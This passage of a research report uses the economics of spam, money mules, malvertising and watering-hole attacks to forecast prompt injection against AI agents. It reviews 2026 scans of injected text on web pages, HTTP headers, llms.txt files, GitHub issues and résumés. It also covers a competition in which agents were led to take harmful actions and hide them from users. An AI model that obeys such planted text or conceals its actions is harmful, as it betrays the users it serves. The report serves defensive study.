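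Suppose a thief moves $3,000 from a victim's account to a money mule, who withdraws the cash and wires it abroad. When the victim complains, the bank takes the $3,000 back from the mule's account. It cannot recall the wire, so the mule is now $3,000 short. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the thief has really robbed the mule.

As a hypothetical example, a thief might have 10,000 stolen passwords but only 20 mules, each able to make two transfers of $3,000. The thief could then move $120,000 before the mules take their share. Another 10,000 passwords would not raise that total, but another 20 mules would double it. *Phishing and Money Mules* identifies the recruitment of mules as the bottleneck in online fraud. Passwords are so plentiful that, according to Herley, they sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

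*On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) recounts the journalist Brian Krebs's objection that the main victims of this kind of theft are small and medium-sized businesses, which are liable for their losses. Regulation E protects only consumers, so the objection limits the claim that mules bear the loss. It has less effect on the claim that mules are scarce, because a thief who robs a business still wants to move the money out of reach before anyone notices, and using a mule is a common way to do that.

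Infected computers sell for little. Herley cites prices of $100 to $180 per thousand in developed countries. Storm's malware spam was infecting an estimated 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day, and at those somewhat later prices a day's infections would have sold for $1,500 at most. The pharmacy spam had a much lower conversion rate but brought in several times as much, because each conversion included a card payment.

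### Who gets the mail

If sending costs almost nothing, we might expect a mass attacker to target everyone equally. *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails that Gmail detected between April and August 2020. Attackers targeted an average of 17 million users each week. The study modeled how a user's chance of being targeted varied with age, country, security settings, devices, use of email and earlier data breaches.

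The odds of receiving an attack were more than five times higher for people whose email address and other details had leaked in a data breach at another company. The odds were more than twice as high in some countries, including Australia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, as in the United States, although the United States received the most attacks in total. People over 65 had 1.5 times the odds of those aged 18 to 24.

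The breach effect probably arises because leaked addresses circulate in lists that anyone can reuse, so the attacker selects victims without studying them. Some attackers also selected victims by language. Most of the attacks were in English, but 78% of those on users in Japan were in Japanese. One translation serves a whole country, so the cost per person stays close to zero.

Of about 406,000 phishing campaigns, 91% sent fewer than 1,000 emails, and 80% lasted less than a week. Simoiu and colleagues think attackers kept changing their campaigns to avoid detection. The largest tenth of campaigns sent 76% of the phishing emails, compared with 61% for malware. Malware volume changed more over time than phishing volume did. Gmail detected fewer than 500,000 malware emails a week until the Emotet botnet became active again in July, then 224 million in the peak week.

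The study covers only attacks that Gmail recognized, and it took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when providers were seeing more phishing than usual. It also measures who received attacks, which may differ from who lost money. For example, an older person with a leaked address may get five times as much phishing and still lose nothing if the filter catches it all.

### What this suggests about prompt injection

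None of these researchers was writing about AI agents, so the predictions that follow are inferences from older crimes.

People who plant instructions for profit will probably tolerate success rates that would look like total failure in a laboratory. Storm's pharmacy spam failed more than 99.99999% of the time, and its operators kept sending it. A text that nearly every agent ignores may still be profitable if enough agents read it, so there will probably be many attempts for each victim. The volume that matters is the number of agent visits. The number of planted pages could be modest, because one popular page can reach thousands of agents, whereas a spammer has to send another message to reach another person.

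The same wording should turn up on many unrelated pages, because copying a text takes less work than writing and testing a new one. But the Gmail campaigns suggest that attackers have to change a text once developers learn to detect it, so a successful text should appear in a series of slightly different versions, each quickly replaced by the next. Texts that no longer work may stay on web pages for years, since nobody earns anything by removing them, and a count of planted texts will then overstate the number of active attackers.

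A few operators should account for most of the injection volume. Five pharmacy programs were behind about 82% of the spam volume that Levchenko and colleagues classified. Storm's finances suggest that the advantage lies in owning the means of distribution. For injection, the owners would be people who already run spam operations or large numbers of junk websites. This prediction is less certain than the others, because anyone with a web page can plant an injection without a botnet. If thousands of amateurs do so, the concentration may appear only in the payments, with many differently worded texts leading to the same few shops or payment accounts.

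The difficulty of making money should limit for-profit prompt injection more than the difficulty of fooling agents does. Thieves already have more stolen bank passwords than they can use, and injections that make agents hand over passwords add to that surplus. An injection that steers agents toward the attacker's own product needs no money mule, because the buyer pays in the ordinary way. One that obtains a cryptocurrency payment needs neither a mule nor a merchant account. Profit-seekers should therefore prefer self-promotion and cryptocurrency to password theft. Where they rely on card payments, card companies and banks may be able to do more against them than filters that look for suspicious text.

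Even untargeted injections should reach some users far more than others. In email, they will probably go first to people whose addresses have leaked, because spammers already have those addresses. On the web, exposure will depend on what users ask their agents to do, and an agent shopping for cheap medicines will encounter more planted text than one looking up train times.

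## Malicious adverts and watering-hole sites: attacking through pages people already visit

Spammers have to send a message to every person they want to reach. Other attackers put malicious content on a web page and wait for people to open it, and an injected page reaches an AI agent in the same way. To use a page that people already visit, they can buy advertising space on it (malvertising) or break into a site chosen for its visitors (a watering-hole attack).

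Both methods often use drive-by downloads, in which a page exploits a flaw in the visitor's browser, or in an add-on such as Java, to install malware without the visitor's consent. Herley counts drive-by downloads as mass attacks because one malicious page can infect any number of visitors. The attacker still has to get visitors to the page, and the two methods differ in how much that costs and which people they reach.

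### Buying an audience

A website that carries advertisements usually leaves space on the page for a company called an ad exchange to fill. The exchange runs an automatic auction among advertisers for each impression, which is one display of an advertisement to one visitor. Prices are normally set per thousand impressions. The site's owner does not choose the advertisement and may never see it.

A criminal therefore only has to pass as an advertiser. *Uncovering the secrets of malvertising* (2017) describes fraudulent advertisers who combine social engineering with technical tricks to get into ad platforms. Reputable exchanges try to keep them out, but a company that buys an ad space can auction it again. In *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue*, Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues (2014) found spaces that went through as many as 15 auctions before showing a legitimate advertisement, and as many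 as 30 before showing a malicious one. In the longest chains, the last few auctions typically involved only networks that the team had caught serving malicious advertisements. A site that deals only with a well-known exchange can therefore still show a malicious advertisement.

An attacker can choose which of the people who see an advertisement to attack. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes a Russian service called Traffbiz, which paid website owners $1.60 per thousand visits from users in Russia to add a banner to their pages. Visitors from Russia were sent to a server that attacked their browsers, while everyone else saw an ordinary banner. This filtering lets the attacker pay only for useful visitors and makes the attack harder for researchers in other countries to find. Attackers also check details of the visitor's browser and device, partly to avoid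 showing the attack to security scanners.

### One advertisement in a hundred

In 2012, Li, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Knowing Your Enemy* that malicious advertising had reached hundreds of top-ranking websites over three months. Zarras and colleagues then measured how common it was. For three months, their software visited a large set of sites every day, reloading each page five times to get different advertisements, and collected 673,596 unique ones. The set included the 10,000 most popular and 10,000 least popular sites in a ranking of one million, a random sample, and pages where an antivirus company had previously seen malicious behaviour.

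The team counted 6,601 incidents, or about 1% of the advertisements. Nearly three-quarters of these came from web domains on more than five blacklists. The share that ordinary users saw could be higher or lower. The team included pages with a bad history, which probably raised the figure. But attackers may have taken the team's software for a scanner and withheld malicious advertisements from it, which would have lowered the figure.

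The 10,000 most popular sites showed 82.3% of the malicious advertisements, roughly in line with their 76.6% share of all advertisements. Zarras and colleagues concluded that attackers cared only about how many computers they infected, not which site delivered the attack. But the least popular sites showed 11.6% of all advertisements and only 6.2% of the malicious ones, so an advertisement there was about half as likely as average to be malicious. This suggests that attackers, if they had any preference, preferred sites with large audiences.

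Such audiences can be very large. Malicious advertisements ran on Yahoo's website for several days around New Year 2014. If they infected 9% of the people who received them, a typical rate, they infected about 27,000 computers an hour.

### Renting the tools

An attacker working alone would have to find flaws in browsers, write code to exploit them, attract visitors, and make money from the infected computers. By 2012, specialists were selling each step separately.

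An exploit kit is a package of attacks on browsers and their add-ons that checks which software a visitor is running and picks an attack to match. According to Grier and colleagues, renting a server with the Blackhole kit installed cost from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month, including technical support. Screenshots of its control panel showed that it infected 9–14% of visitors. The team studied 77,000 malicious web addresses, mostly from Google's Safe Browsing service, and found Blackhole behind 29% of them. Many criminals were thus using one group's code to install many different kinds of malware.

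Attackers who did not want to infect computers themselves could pay a "pay-per-install" service to put their malware on a chosen number of machines that somebody else had infected. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues wrote programs that imitated the software of four such services and, over six months, collected more than 9,000 distinct programs that customers were paying to distribute. Of the world's 20 most common malware families, 12 used pay-per-install.

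The price depended on the country. Herley's figure of $100–180 per thousand machines was for the United States and Britain. A thousand machines cost $20–160 in other European countries and less than $10 in most of the rest of the world. Customers chose countries according to how they made their money. Sellers of fake antivirus software wanted victims who could read the warnings and had a suitable way to pay, so they concentrated on the United States and Europe. The operators of Rustock, a spam botnet, took machines anywhere, because a computer can send spam from any country.

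These prices allow a rough estimate of an attacker's earnings, although they come from two studies and slightly different years. One buyer of web traffic paid between $0.80 and $3 per thousand visits. Suppose an attacker pays $3, infects 9% of the visitors and sells the infected machines for $100 per thousand. Each thousand visits then yields 90 machines worth $9, which leaves $6 after the cost of the traffic. The attacker needs about 83,000 visits to cover a month's rent of Blackhole and makes a profit after that. A middleman would also take part of the sale price, so the real margins were thinner. If the visitors come from a country where machines sell for $8 per thousand, the 90 machines are worth 72 cents, which is less than the traffic cost. Attackers therefore have a good reason to filter visitors by country, even in an attack that makes no other distinction between them.

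Because tools were cheap, criminals also competed for the same computers. Caballero and colleagues ran one pay-per-install program in a controlled environment, and in less than ten minutes it had led to the installation of a collection of malware from different criminals. Each addition made a real owner more likely to notice something wrong and clean the machine.

The trade later spread to software that is unwanted but not always illegal, such as programs that insert advertisements into web pages. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* found that developers paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation. The networks that distributed these programs accounted for more than 60 million attempted downloads a week, nearly three times as many as malware.

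Attackers replaced the domains hosting their exploits much more often than the pages that brought them visitors, because an audience is harder to replace than a server. In the data that Grier and colleagues studied, the exploit domains lasted a median of only 2.5 hours. The domains that sent visitors there, many of them legitimate sites that attackers had broken into, had been active for a median of 44 days.

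### The VOHO campaign

In the summer of 2012 the security company RSA investigated a series of watering-hole attacks that it called VOHO. RSA hid the names of the compromised sites, but Krebs on Security (2012) found several in visitor logs that Google had saved. They included the sites of Rockland Trust, a Massachusetts bank; the government of Prince George's County, Maryland, next to Washington; and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Two others belonged to the Carter Center and the National Democratic Institute, which both work on democracy abroad.

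The attackers had altered these sites to silently redirect visitors to another compromised site, which belonged to curling enthusiasts in Toronto and held the code that attacked the visitors' computers. The first wave, in June and July, used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed. The second, from July 16 to 18, used a Java flaw that Oracle had patched less than a month before, so it worked only against people who had not updated Java.

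RSA found that the sites had redirected 32,160 computers from 731 organisations. Of these, 3,934 (12%) downloaded the attack files, which RSA took as a sign of successful infection. RSA considered this rate very high, but it is within the range that Blackhole's customers were getting from ordinary web traffic, so choosing the sites carefully does not seem to have made visitors easier to infect. It did give the attackers a different set of victims. The wider series of watering-hole attacks reached defense, government, finance, healthcare and utilities.

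Krebs on Security reported several strong connections between these attacks and Aurora, the break-ins at Google and other large organisations in late 2009. Google had said that Aurora came from China. A Chinese espionage group is therefore the most likely culprit, though shared tools and methods are weaker evidence than a confession or indictment.

A criminal would have made little money from the campaign. At the highest pay-per-install price, 3,934 machines were worth about $700, and the Yahoo advertisements would have infected that many in nine minutes. But a spy may need only one machine, if it belongs to the right person. The attackers still had to work out which machines mattered, since most visitors to a local bank's website are just its customers.

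### Letting the victims sort themselves

Herley's targeted attacker has to search for people with a telling trait. In a watering-hole attack, the trait is visiting the site, so these people come to the attacker. Suppose, as an invented example, that a spy wants to reach the 1,000 employees of one agency in a country with 100 million internet users, so d is one in 100,000. A local website has 20,000 visitors, 200 of whom work for the agency, so the density among its visitors is one in 100, a thousand times higher. To reach 200 employees through randomly placed advertisements, the spy would have to buy about 20 million visits, which would cost $60,000 at $3 per thousand. The advertisements would also expose the attack to a thousand times as many people as the website would, any of whom might report it.

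Most of the cost of a watering-hole attack is fixed, as in a mass attack, but it reaches fewer people. The attacker chooses a site for who visits it and would lose that advantage by making the audience much bigger. Breaking in therefore has to be worth the cost for only a few victims, which is a cost governments are often willing to pay but thieves usually are not.

Some attackers narrow the audience further. In a campaign discovered in early 2017, attackers compromised the website of Poland's financial regulator, which banks have reason to visit. The site redirected visitors to an exploit kit set to install malware only on computers at about 150 specific internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Banks Hit by Watering Hole Blitz*. The addresses belonged to 104 organisations in 31 countries, most of them banks. The malware had links to the Lazarus group, which investigators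 associate with North Korea. IBTimes UK's *Lazarus* reported that nobody had yet found evidence of thefts. If money was the aim, the campaign is an exception to the rule that watering holes are used for spying, but it is consistent with Herley's argument because a bank is worth far more than the average visitor.

One kit of iPhone exploits was used in all three kinds of attack during 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the kit, which contained 23 exploits. In February a customer of a surveillance company was using it against carefully chosen people. In the summer a suspected Russian espionage group put it on many compromised Ukrainian websites, including shops and suppliers of industrial equipment, and attacked only selected iPhone users from one location. By the end of the year criminals in China had put it on a large number of fake websites, mostly about finance,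 which attacked any vulnerable iPhone regardless of location. Their malware looked for cryptocurrency wallets. According to SecurityWeek, the security company iVerify called this the first publicly observed mass exploitation of iPhones.

Google does not know how the kit changed hands but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. The order in which it changed hands makes economic sense. A secret exploit loses its value once defenders discover it, and each extra victim makes discovery more likely, so its first owners have reason to use it sparingly. Apple had fixed the flaws in newer versions of its software by the time the criminals got the kit, so they had little secrecy left to protect and could try to attack anyone who had not updated.

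In a sense, the criminals also chose their victims by site, since people who visit a cryptocurrency exchange are much more likely than average to have a wallet worth stealing. A fake exchange attracts these people without the attacker having to hack an existing site. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes the Russian group still running watering-hole attacks on Ukrainian sites in March 2026, with a newer set of exploits.

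### Where injected text is likely to appear

None of these sources makes predictions about prompt injection, so those that follow are this report's own inferences.

People who plant instructions for profit should want the busiest pages they can get, but whether they will pay for space depends on what share of the visitors are agents. Suppose a planted text works on one agent visit in a hundred and brings in $50 each time, making an agent visit worth 50 cents. If advertising costs $3 per thousand visits, human or agent, the attacker breaks even when six of those visits come from agents. Below that share the attacker loses money, because nearly all of it goes on human visitors, who cannot be injected. Profit-seekers should therefore start with busy places that are free to post in, such as product listings, reviews and comments, and move to advertisements as agents become more common. An advertisement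 that also cheats human readers could be profitable with fewer agent visits. Attackers could also target the software that checks advertisements, and at least one scam advertisement has already carried instructions for an AI reviewer.

Some agents will never see the advertisements, because they read only the main text of a page or use a browser that blocks advertising. Malvertising was also effective in large part because it could exploit software flaws without the visitor's cooperation. But an advertisement containing a prompt injection has to get the agent to obey it, and developers can train agents to be especially suspicious of advertising.

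Attackers can target a particular group by planting text in pages its agents are likely to read, such as the manual for a specialised piece of software, a regulator's guidance, or a tender document that only a few suppliers will open. Injection may be cheaper than a traditional watering-hole attack, since the attacker can sometimes publish a new page instead of breaking into an existing one. An agent looking for the answer to an obscure question may open whatever page seems to answer it, even if its user has never heard of the site. Add-ons for agents are an even better place to find victims, because practically everyone who installs one has an agent.

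An injection on a specialist page will often succeed only a few times. If one in a hundred of VOHO's 32,160 visitors had been an agent, and the injected text had worked on one agent in a hundred, the attackers would have had about three successes. That might be enough for a spy, but a thief would need each success to be worth a lot. Injections on specialist pages will therefore probably target documents and access more often than small payments.

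If the history of Coruna is typical, the best injection techniques will first be used against a few valuable victims and reach mass attackers later, once developers have begun to defend against them. But one case is weak evidence, and planted text is much easier to copy than an iPhone exploit, so its first users may not be able to keep it to themselves for long.

Attackers who can recognise the agents they want will also have a reason to show the planted text only to them, as Traffbiz did with visitors from Russia. A web scan would then find text planted by careless attackers and amateurs more easily than text planted by professionals. It would be especially likely to miss text on a specialist page meant for a few organisations.

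## Scans of the public web: who plants instructions for AI agents, and how many

Researchers need a searchable copy of the web to count prompt injections. Most use Common Crawl, an organisation that downloads billions of pages a month and publishes the copies. The archive leaves out pages behind a login and sites that block crawlers, so it contains little social media and no email. Four teams published searches of it between April and October 2026.

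### Eight pages in a million

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched about half of the October 2025 archive. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The team searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, because having a language model read every page would have cost too much. They collected phrases from earlier research and news reports, then swapped in synonyms to expand the list to 3,963.

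The search produced 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. The team grouped similar matches, inspected them, and kept only those that worked as instructions to a machine. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million and one host in 87,000.

These pages can reach many agents even if any one user's agent rarely opens one. An agent that opened 50 random pages a day would come across one about every seven years, but a million such agents would together come across about 400 a day. Real agents don't pick pages at random, so the true figures depend on what users ask for.

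The team found another 3,312 injections with Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, bringing the total to 15,387 on 2,042 hosts. The additional injections add to the evidence on wording and aims, but they can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the team retrieved only pages that matched its search phrases.

### Site owners, and hardly any thieves

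Site operators planted 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that sites publish for other people, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. The landlord in OpenAI's example would belong in this group. Only 1.8% were in comments and other posts by users.

These shares depend heavily on whether one counts injections or hosts. An operator can add a text to every page of a site with one change to the server's settings, and the 9,731 injections by operators came from 179 hosts. The 220 in user posts were spread over 81 hosts, so users were responsible on more than a quarter of the affected sites. A few hundred operators and commenters, plus at most about 2,000 listing authors, may be responsible for all the injections.

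Khodayari and colleagues then sorted all 15,387 texts by aim. A text can have several aims, so the figures add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the AI's task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improving a reputation or search ranking | 1,521 | 139 |
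| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Nearly all the disruptive texts are meant to make the model produce garbage, and only 157 are meant to make it run a command. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine target the AI system's own standing instructions and four target secrets such as passwords. Reputation is the only common aim with an obvious route to money, and two sites seeking citations from AI systems account for about a third of the cases with that aim.

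The team sorted the texts into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of the injections. Much of this repetition occurs within single sites, rather than through the copying between sites that a profitable trade would produce. Six of the ten most common templates appeared on five hosts or fewer, and only two appeared on more than 15. One of these two is an instruction to produce random numbers (373 hosts), and the other is an instruction to repeat a fixed text endlessly (1,018 hosts). Neither directly makes money for its author. The second appeared almost exactly once per host, so a single owner or a piece of shared server software may be behind it.

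Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. This overstates how long planted texts last, because the team started with texts that had survived until October 2025. When they revisited the live pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections written into the page itself were gone, often because a listing had expired or a form had changed. By comparison, most phishing campaigns in the Gmail study lasted less than a week, so a text that stays up unchanged for a year is probably not part of an actively run business.

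Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Job and shopping sites had higher rates even among the most popular sites. People seeking profit would probably have chosen busier sites, although popular sites may be better at keeping planted text out.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections by giving 13 models the page containing each one, in four formats, and asking for a summary. The models followed the planted text in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

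Small models, those with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), obeyed the planted instructions most often. They did so in 4.2% of all their runs, and in 8% when they received the page as plain text. Two closed models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-5.4, obeyed in 0.6% of all runs, but that average includes formats in which they almost never obeyed. On plain text alone, every group of larger or closed models obeyed in 2.4% to 3.4% of runs.

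The format in which a model receives a page matters because about 87% of the injections were placed where a human visitor would not see them. The page's code contains signs that the text is hidden, but converting the page to plain text removes them, so the injection looks like any other sentence. Keeping the code is only a partial remedy. Models given a page's full code failed to produce a usable answer in about a fifth of runs, usually because the page was too long, and they could not follow an injection in those runs.

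The most exposed users are therefore those whose software feeds plain text to a small, cheap model, for instance to compare prices across thousands of shops. People who use a large company's assistant are less exposed. This mostly works against thieves, because a price-comparison program seldom has access to a mailbox or a bank account.

The test covered only summaries, and the models had no tools. A model that adds a silly sentence to a summary might well refuse to send money. But the 100 texts were mostly pranks and protests, and someone trying to make money would put more work into the wording. In six runs the model pointed out the planted text and followed it anyway, so recognising an injection did not guarantee safety.

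### What other scans found

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a search of Common Crawl for common injection phrases. Its researchers had the company's Gemini model judge each text's purpose, then checked the results by hand. They found pranks, requests to add helpful context to summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number of texts tried to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Hardly anyone used the more advanced methods for stealing data that security researchers had published in 2025.

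Google reported that the number of malicious texts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. But Google gave only the percentage, so the rise could have been from 25 texts to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with a report that the security company Forcepoint published the same week. Neither company saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. The random-number text suggests a less worrying explanation, which is that pranksters may have copied the templates from each other.

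A month earlier, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had reported a more criminal mix in *Fooling AI Agents*, based on the company's own monitoring. The most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Three aims that the team associates with financial gain were less common: getting a scam past an AI moderator (9.5%), pushing a malicious site up the rankings (8.1%) and making an agent pay for something (6.2%). Unit 42's chart gives 5.5% for getting a scam past a moderator, but the shares add up to nearly 100% only with 9.5%.

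By Unit 42's figures, nearly a quarter of the injections were attempts to get money, compared with about a tenth in the full set that Khodayari and colleagues collected. Unit 42 did not publish the total, so readers can't convert the percentages into page counts. Security companies also focus their monitoring on suspicious sites, which would raise the share of criminal injections.

Two newer scans looked at places that people rarely see. In one of them, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026), who works for the security company Signals Corps, searched the headers of 217 million server responses from September 2026. Headers are technical notes that a server sends with each page and that browsers don't display. Andrews found 7,959 sites that used them to address AI systems. Nearly all of these sites just pointed to another resource, such as a guide to the site. Thirty sites sent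 injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

Andrews also tested whether Anthropic's Claude models, running in the coding agent Claude Code, would act on planted headers. They did not by default, but they did in seven of nine runs when the user's request included an ordinary-sounding instruction to follow the site's directions.

The other scan examined llms.txt, a file in which a site's owner can describe the site for language models. It seems an obvious place for an injection because only machines are meant to read it. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files. Ten matched the pattern of a classic injection, and Common Crawl judged four of them genuine after reading them. Technically minded people wrote all four as jokes or to make a point. A separate Signals Corps scan of llms.txt responses from 113,457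 sites found two attempts.

However, another 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as to recommend the owner's product or leave out competitors. These are prompt injections in the sense used here, and they were about 25 times as common as the classic kind. A search for instructions to drop the existing task would probably miss most of them. The same problem affects Khodayari and colleagues' finding that 99% of injections are attempts to override the model's task, because many of their search phrases were chosen to find such attempts. Their count is therefore least reliable for quiet self-promotion, which is one of the easiest ways to make money from an injection.

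### Where people expect an AI to be reading

An injection on an ordinary web page may go months before an agent reads it. Someone who plants one on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, can be much surer that an agent will read it. Anyone with an account can file an "issue", such as a bug report, and many projects have agents that read every new issue. Some of these agents have credentials that let them change the project's code.

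Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, comments and proposed code changes, most from June to September 2026. They looked for text, whatever its wording, that agents receive but GitHub does not display to people. Language models filtered the results, and reviewers then checked each of the remaining 5,251 items.

The GitHub scan found 2,281 confirmed texts aimed at AI systems, or 16 per million items. The paper compares this with 13 per million on the web, but the web figure includes injections from Censys and Shodan, and Common Crawl alone gives ten per million. Two-thirds of the GitHub texts were notes from projects to their own agents, which this report does not count as prompt injections. Only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, about one in 3.3 million items.

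These few attacks look very different from the ones on the web. Nineteen tried to steal passwords or other secrets, compared with four in the whole web collection. Twenty-four addressed a particular agent run by the project, and nine named that agent's tools, so the attacker must have studied how the project had set it up. Nineteen targeted projects belonging to six large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

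The attackers were not necessarily criminals. Their accounts were typically almost three years old, and six of the attacks sent data to services popular with security researchers. Several of the targets also pay rewards for reporting security flaws, so an attacker could make money from an injection legally and without a money mule.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks on five current models that had mock tools. Four models never followed the injected instructions. The fifth, a small, fast model, carried out eight of the 43 attacks at least in part, including four of the 19 designed to extract secrets. Projects have good reason to choose small, fast models for agents that must read every new issue. Unlike weak models used for price comparison, these models may have access to something valuable.

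The number of attacks did not rise over the four months. There were 15 in June, five in July, eight in August and four in September. Eleven of the June attacks came from one account that wanted agents to promote its projects. In November, 34 of the 43 were still online unchanged, and only one of the attacked projects had removed the text.

Job applicants also have reason to expect an AI reader, and they have much more to gain from influencing it than a prankster does. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden text meant to influence screening software in about 1% of them. More than 90% of these texts were lists of skills or invented experience and contained no instructions. Applicants were already hiding such lists in 2019, before employers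 commonly used language models.

That leaves roughly 140 résumés with instructions for an AI, or about 700 per million, nearly 90 times the rate for web pages. Adding the instructions takes almost no extra effort for an applicant who is sending the résumé anyway, and a single success could be worth a year's salary. In one of the two collections, the share of résumés with any kind of hidden text doubled to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants had become more afraid of getting caught.

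Figures for social media are scarce. Google said people had seen injections there but left them for a separate study. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) found injections in about 10% of 137,014 items on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to each other. Keane warns that a single very active agent had distorted an earlier, smaller sample. A site populated by agents is also a poor guide to what people post on ordinary social networks.

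### Why the numbers are low

One possible explanation is that injections are unprofitable. Low success rates cannot be the whole reason, since Storm's operators kept sending spam that almost never produced a sale. An injection that cost $20 to write, worked on 0.6% of agent visits and earned $1 each time it worked would cover its cost after about 3,300 visits. The $1 is the assumption most likely to be wrong, because an attacker has nothing to take from a model that can only summarise a page.

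Google similarly explains that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that in the past an AI system that followed an injected instruction often failed to carry out the malicious action reliably. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

A related explanation is that few agents worth attacking read these pages. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, found that 97% of the llms.txt files on sites using one company's analytics service received no requests in May 2026. An injection in a file that nobody opens earns nothing. The GitHub and résumé results also support this explanation, because people plant instructions more often or aim at more valuable things where an AI is almost certain to read them and can give them something of value.

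But some valuable agents are already reading these files. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes how researchers checked llms.txt files on the sites of defence contractors and other large companies. On 120 sites, the files pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of these names and published harmless packages that would report back when a machine ran them. The first report arrived within an hour. The researchers had planted no instructions, so this was not a prompt injection, but it shows that an attacker who picked the right file would not have waited long. Attackers may just be slow to notice such opportunities.

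The remaining explanation is that the scans miss the serious attackers. Phrase searches certainly miss some, since lists of English phrases overlook other languages and text inside images. They also produce many false alarms, which made up 116 of the 123 matches Nakibly and Babo reviewed when they tried a similar list on a month of GitHub text. Most of these were coincidental wording or people discussing and testing injections. But Nakibly and Babo's main search did not depend on wording and still found very few attacks, which is some evidence against there being many injections that differ from the known ones only in wording.

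Attackers who show the text only to chosen visitors are harder to rule out. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a website could recognise an AI agent and show it a different page from the one people see. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers already recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, and 136 of them classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. A site that shows injections to every AI bot would therefore often show them to Common Crawl, and a scan could find them. Common Crawl would miss injections that a site shows only to one company's shopping agent.

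Web archives don't capture injections sent by email, which attackers have begun to use, as phishing emails reported by Barracuda show. The low counts are therefore better evidence about amateurs than about professionals. Companies that run agents can better measure what archives miss, because they can see what their agents read, including private messages and pages that no crawler receives. Unit 42's monitoring found a higher share of money-seeking injections. We would expect this if archives miss professionals, but also if a security company goes looking for malicious sites.

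## A public attack competition and a criminal market: what a working injection costs

Most injections on the public web come from pranksters and site owners, who have little reason to make them effective. Models seldom follow them. A thief would have reason to test an injection and rewrite it until it worked. Thieves do not publish their costs, but Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has offered prizes to hundreds of people for doing much the same work in public.

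### The competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 entrants attacked 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent used tools such as email, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen.

Each scenario had an ordinary task from a user, a place where the attacker could put text, and a harmful action the attacker wanted the agent to take. In one, an assistant checks the user's email, and the attacker wants it to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

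Entrants succeeded 8,648 times in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2% of the time. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on agents with tools succeeded more often (4.8%) than attacks on agents operating a computer (3.1%) or writing code (2.5%). Attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. How a developer trained its models seemed to matter more than how capable they were.

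A thief would not always need to hide the attack. About 16% of attempts made Gemini 2.5 Pro take the harmful action, and only about half of those also kept the action out of its reply. If the action is an irreversible payment, the user loses the money even if they notice a minute later. Concealment matters more to an attacker who wants to reuse the same text, because a user who notices the attack may report it.

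In other ways the entrants had an easier job than a thief. They could read the conversation up to where their text came in, they knew which action they had to bring about, and they saw the result at once. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attack. But the rates also include every failed draft, many by people with little experience. A skilled attacker who plants only a finished text could succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

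### From attempts to a price

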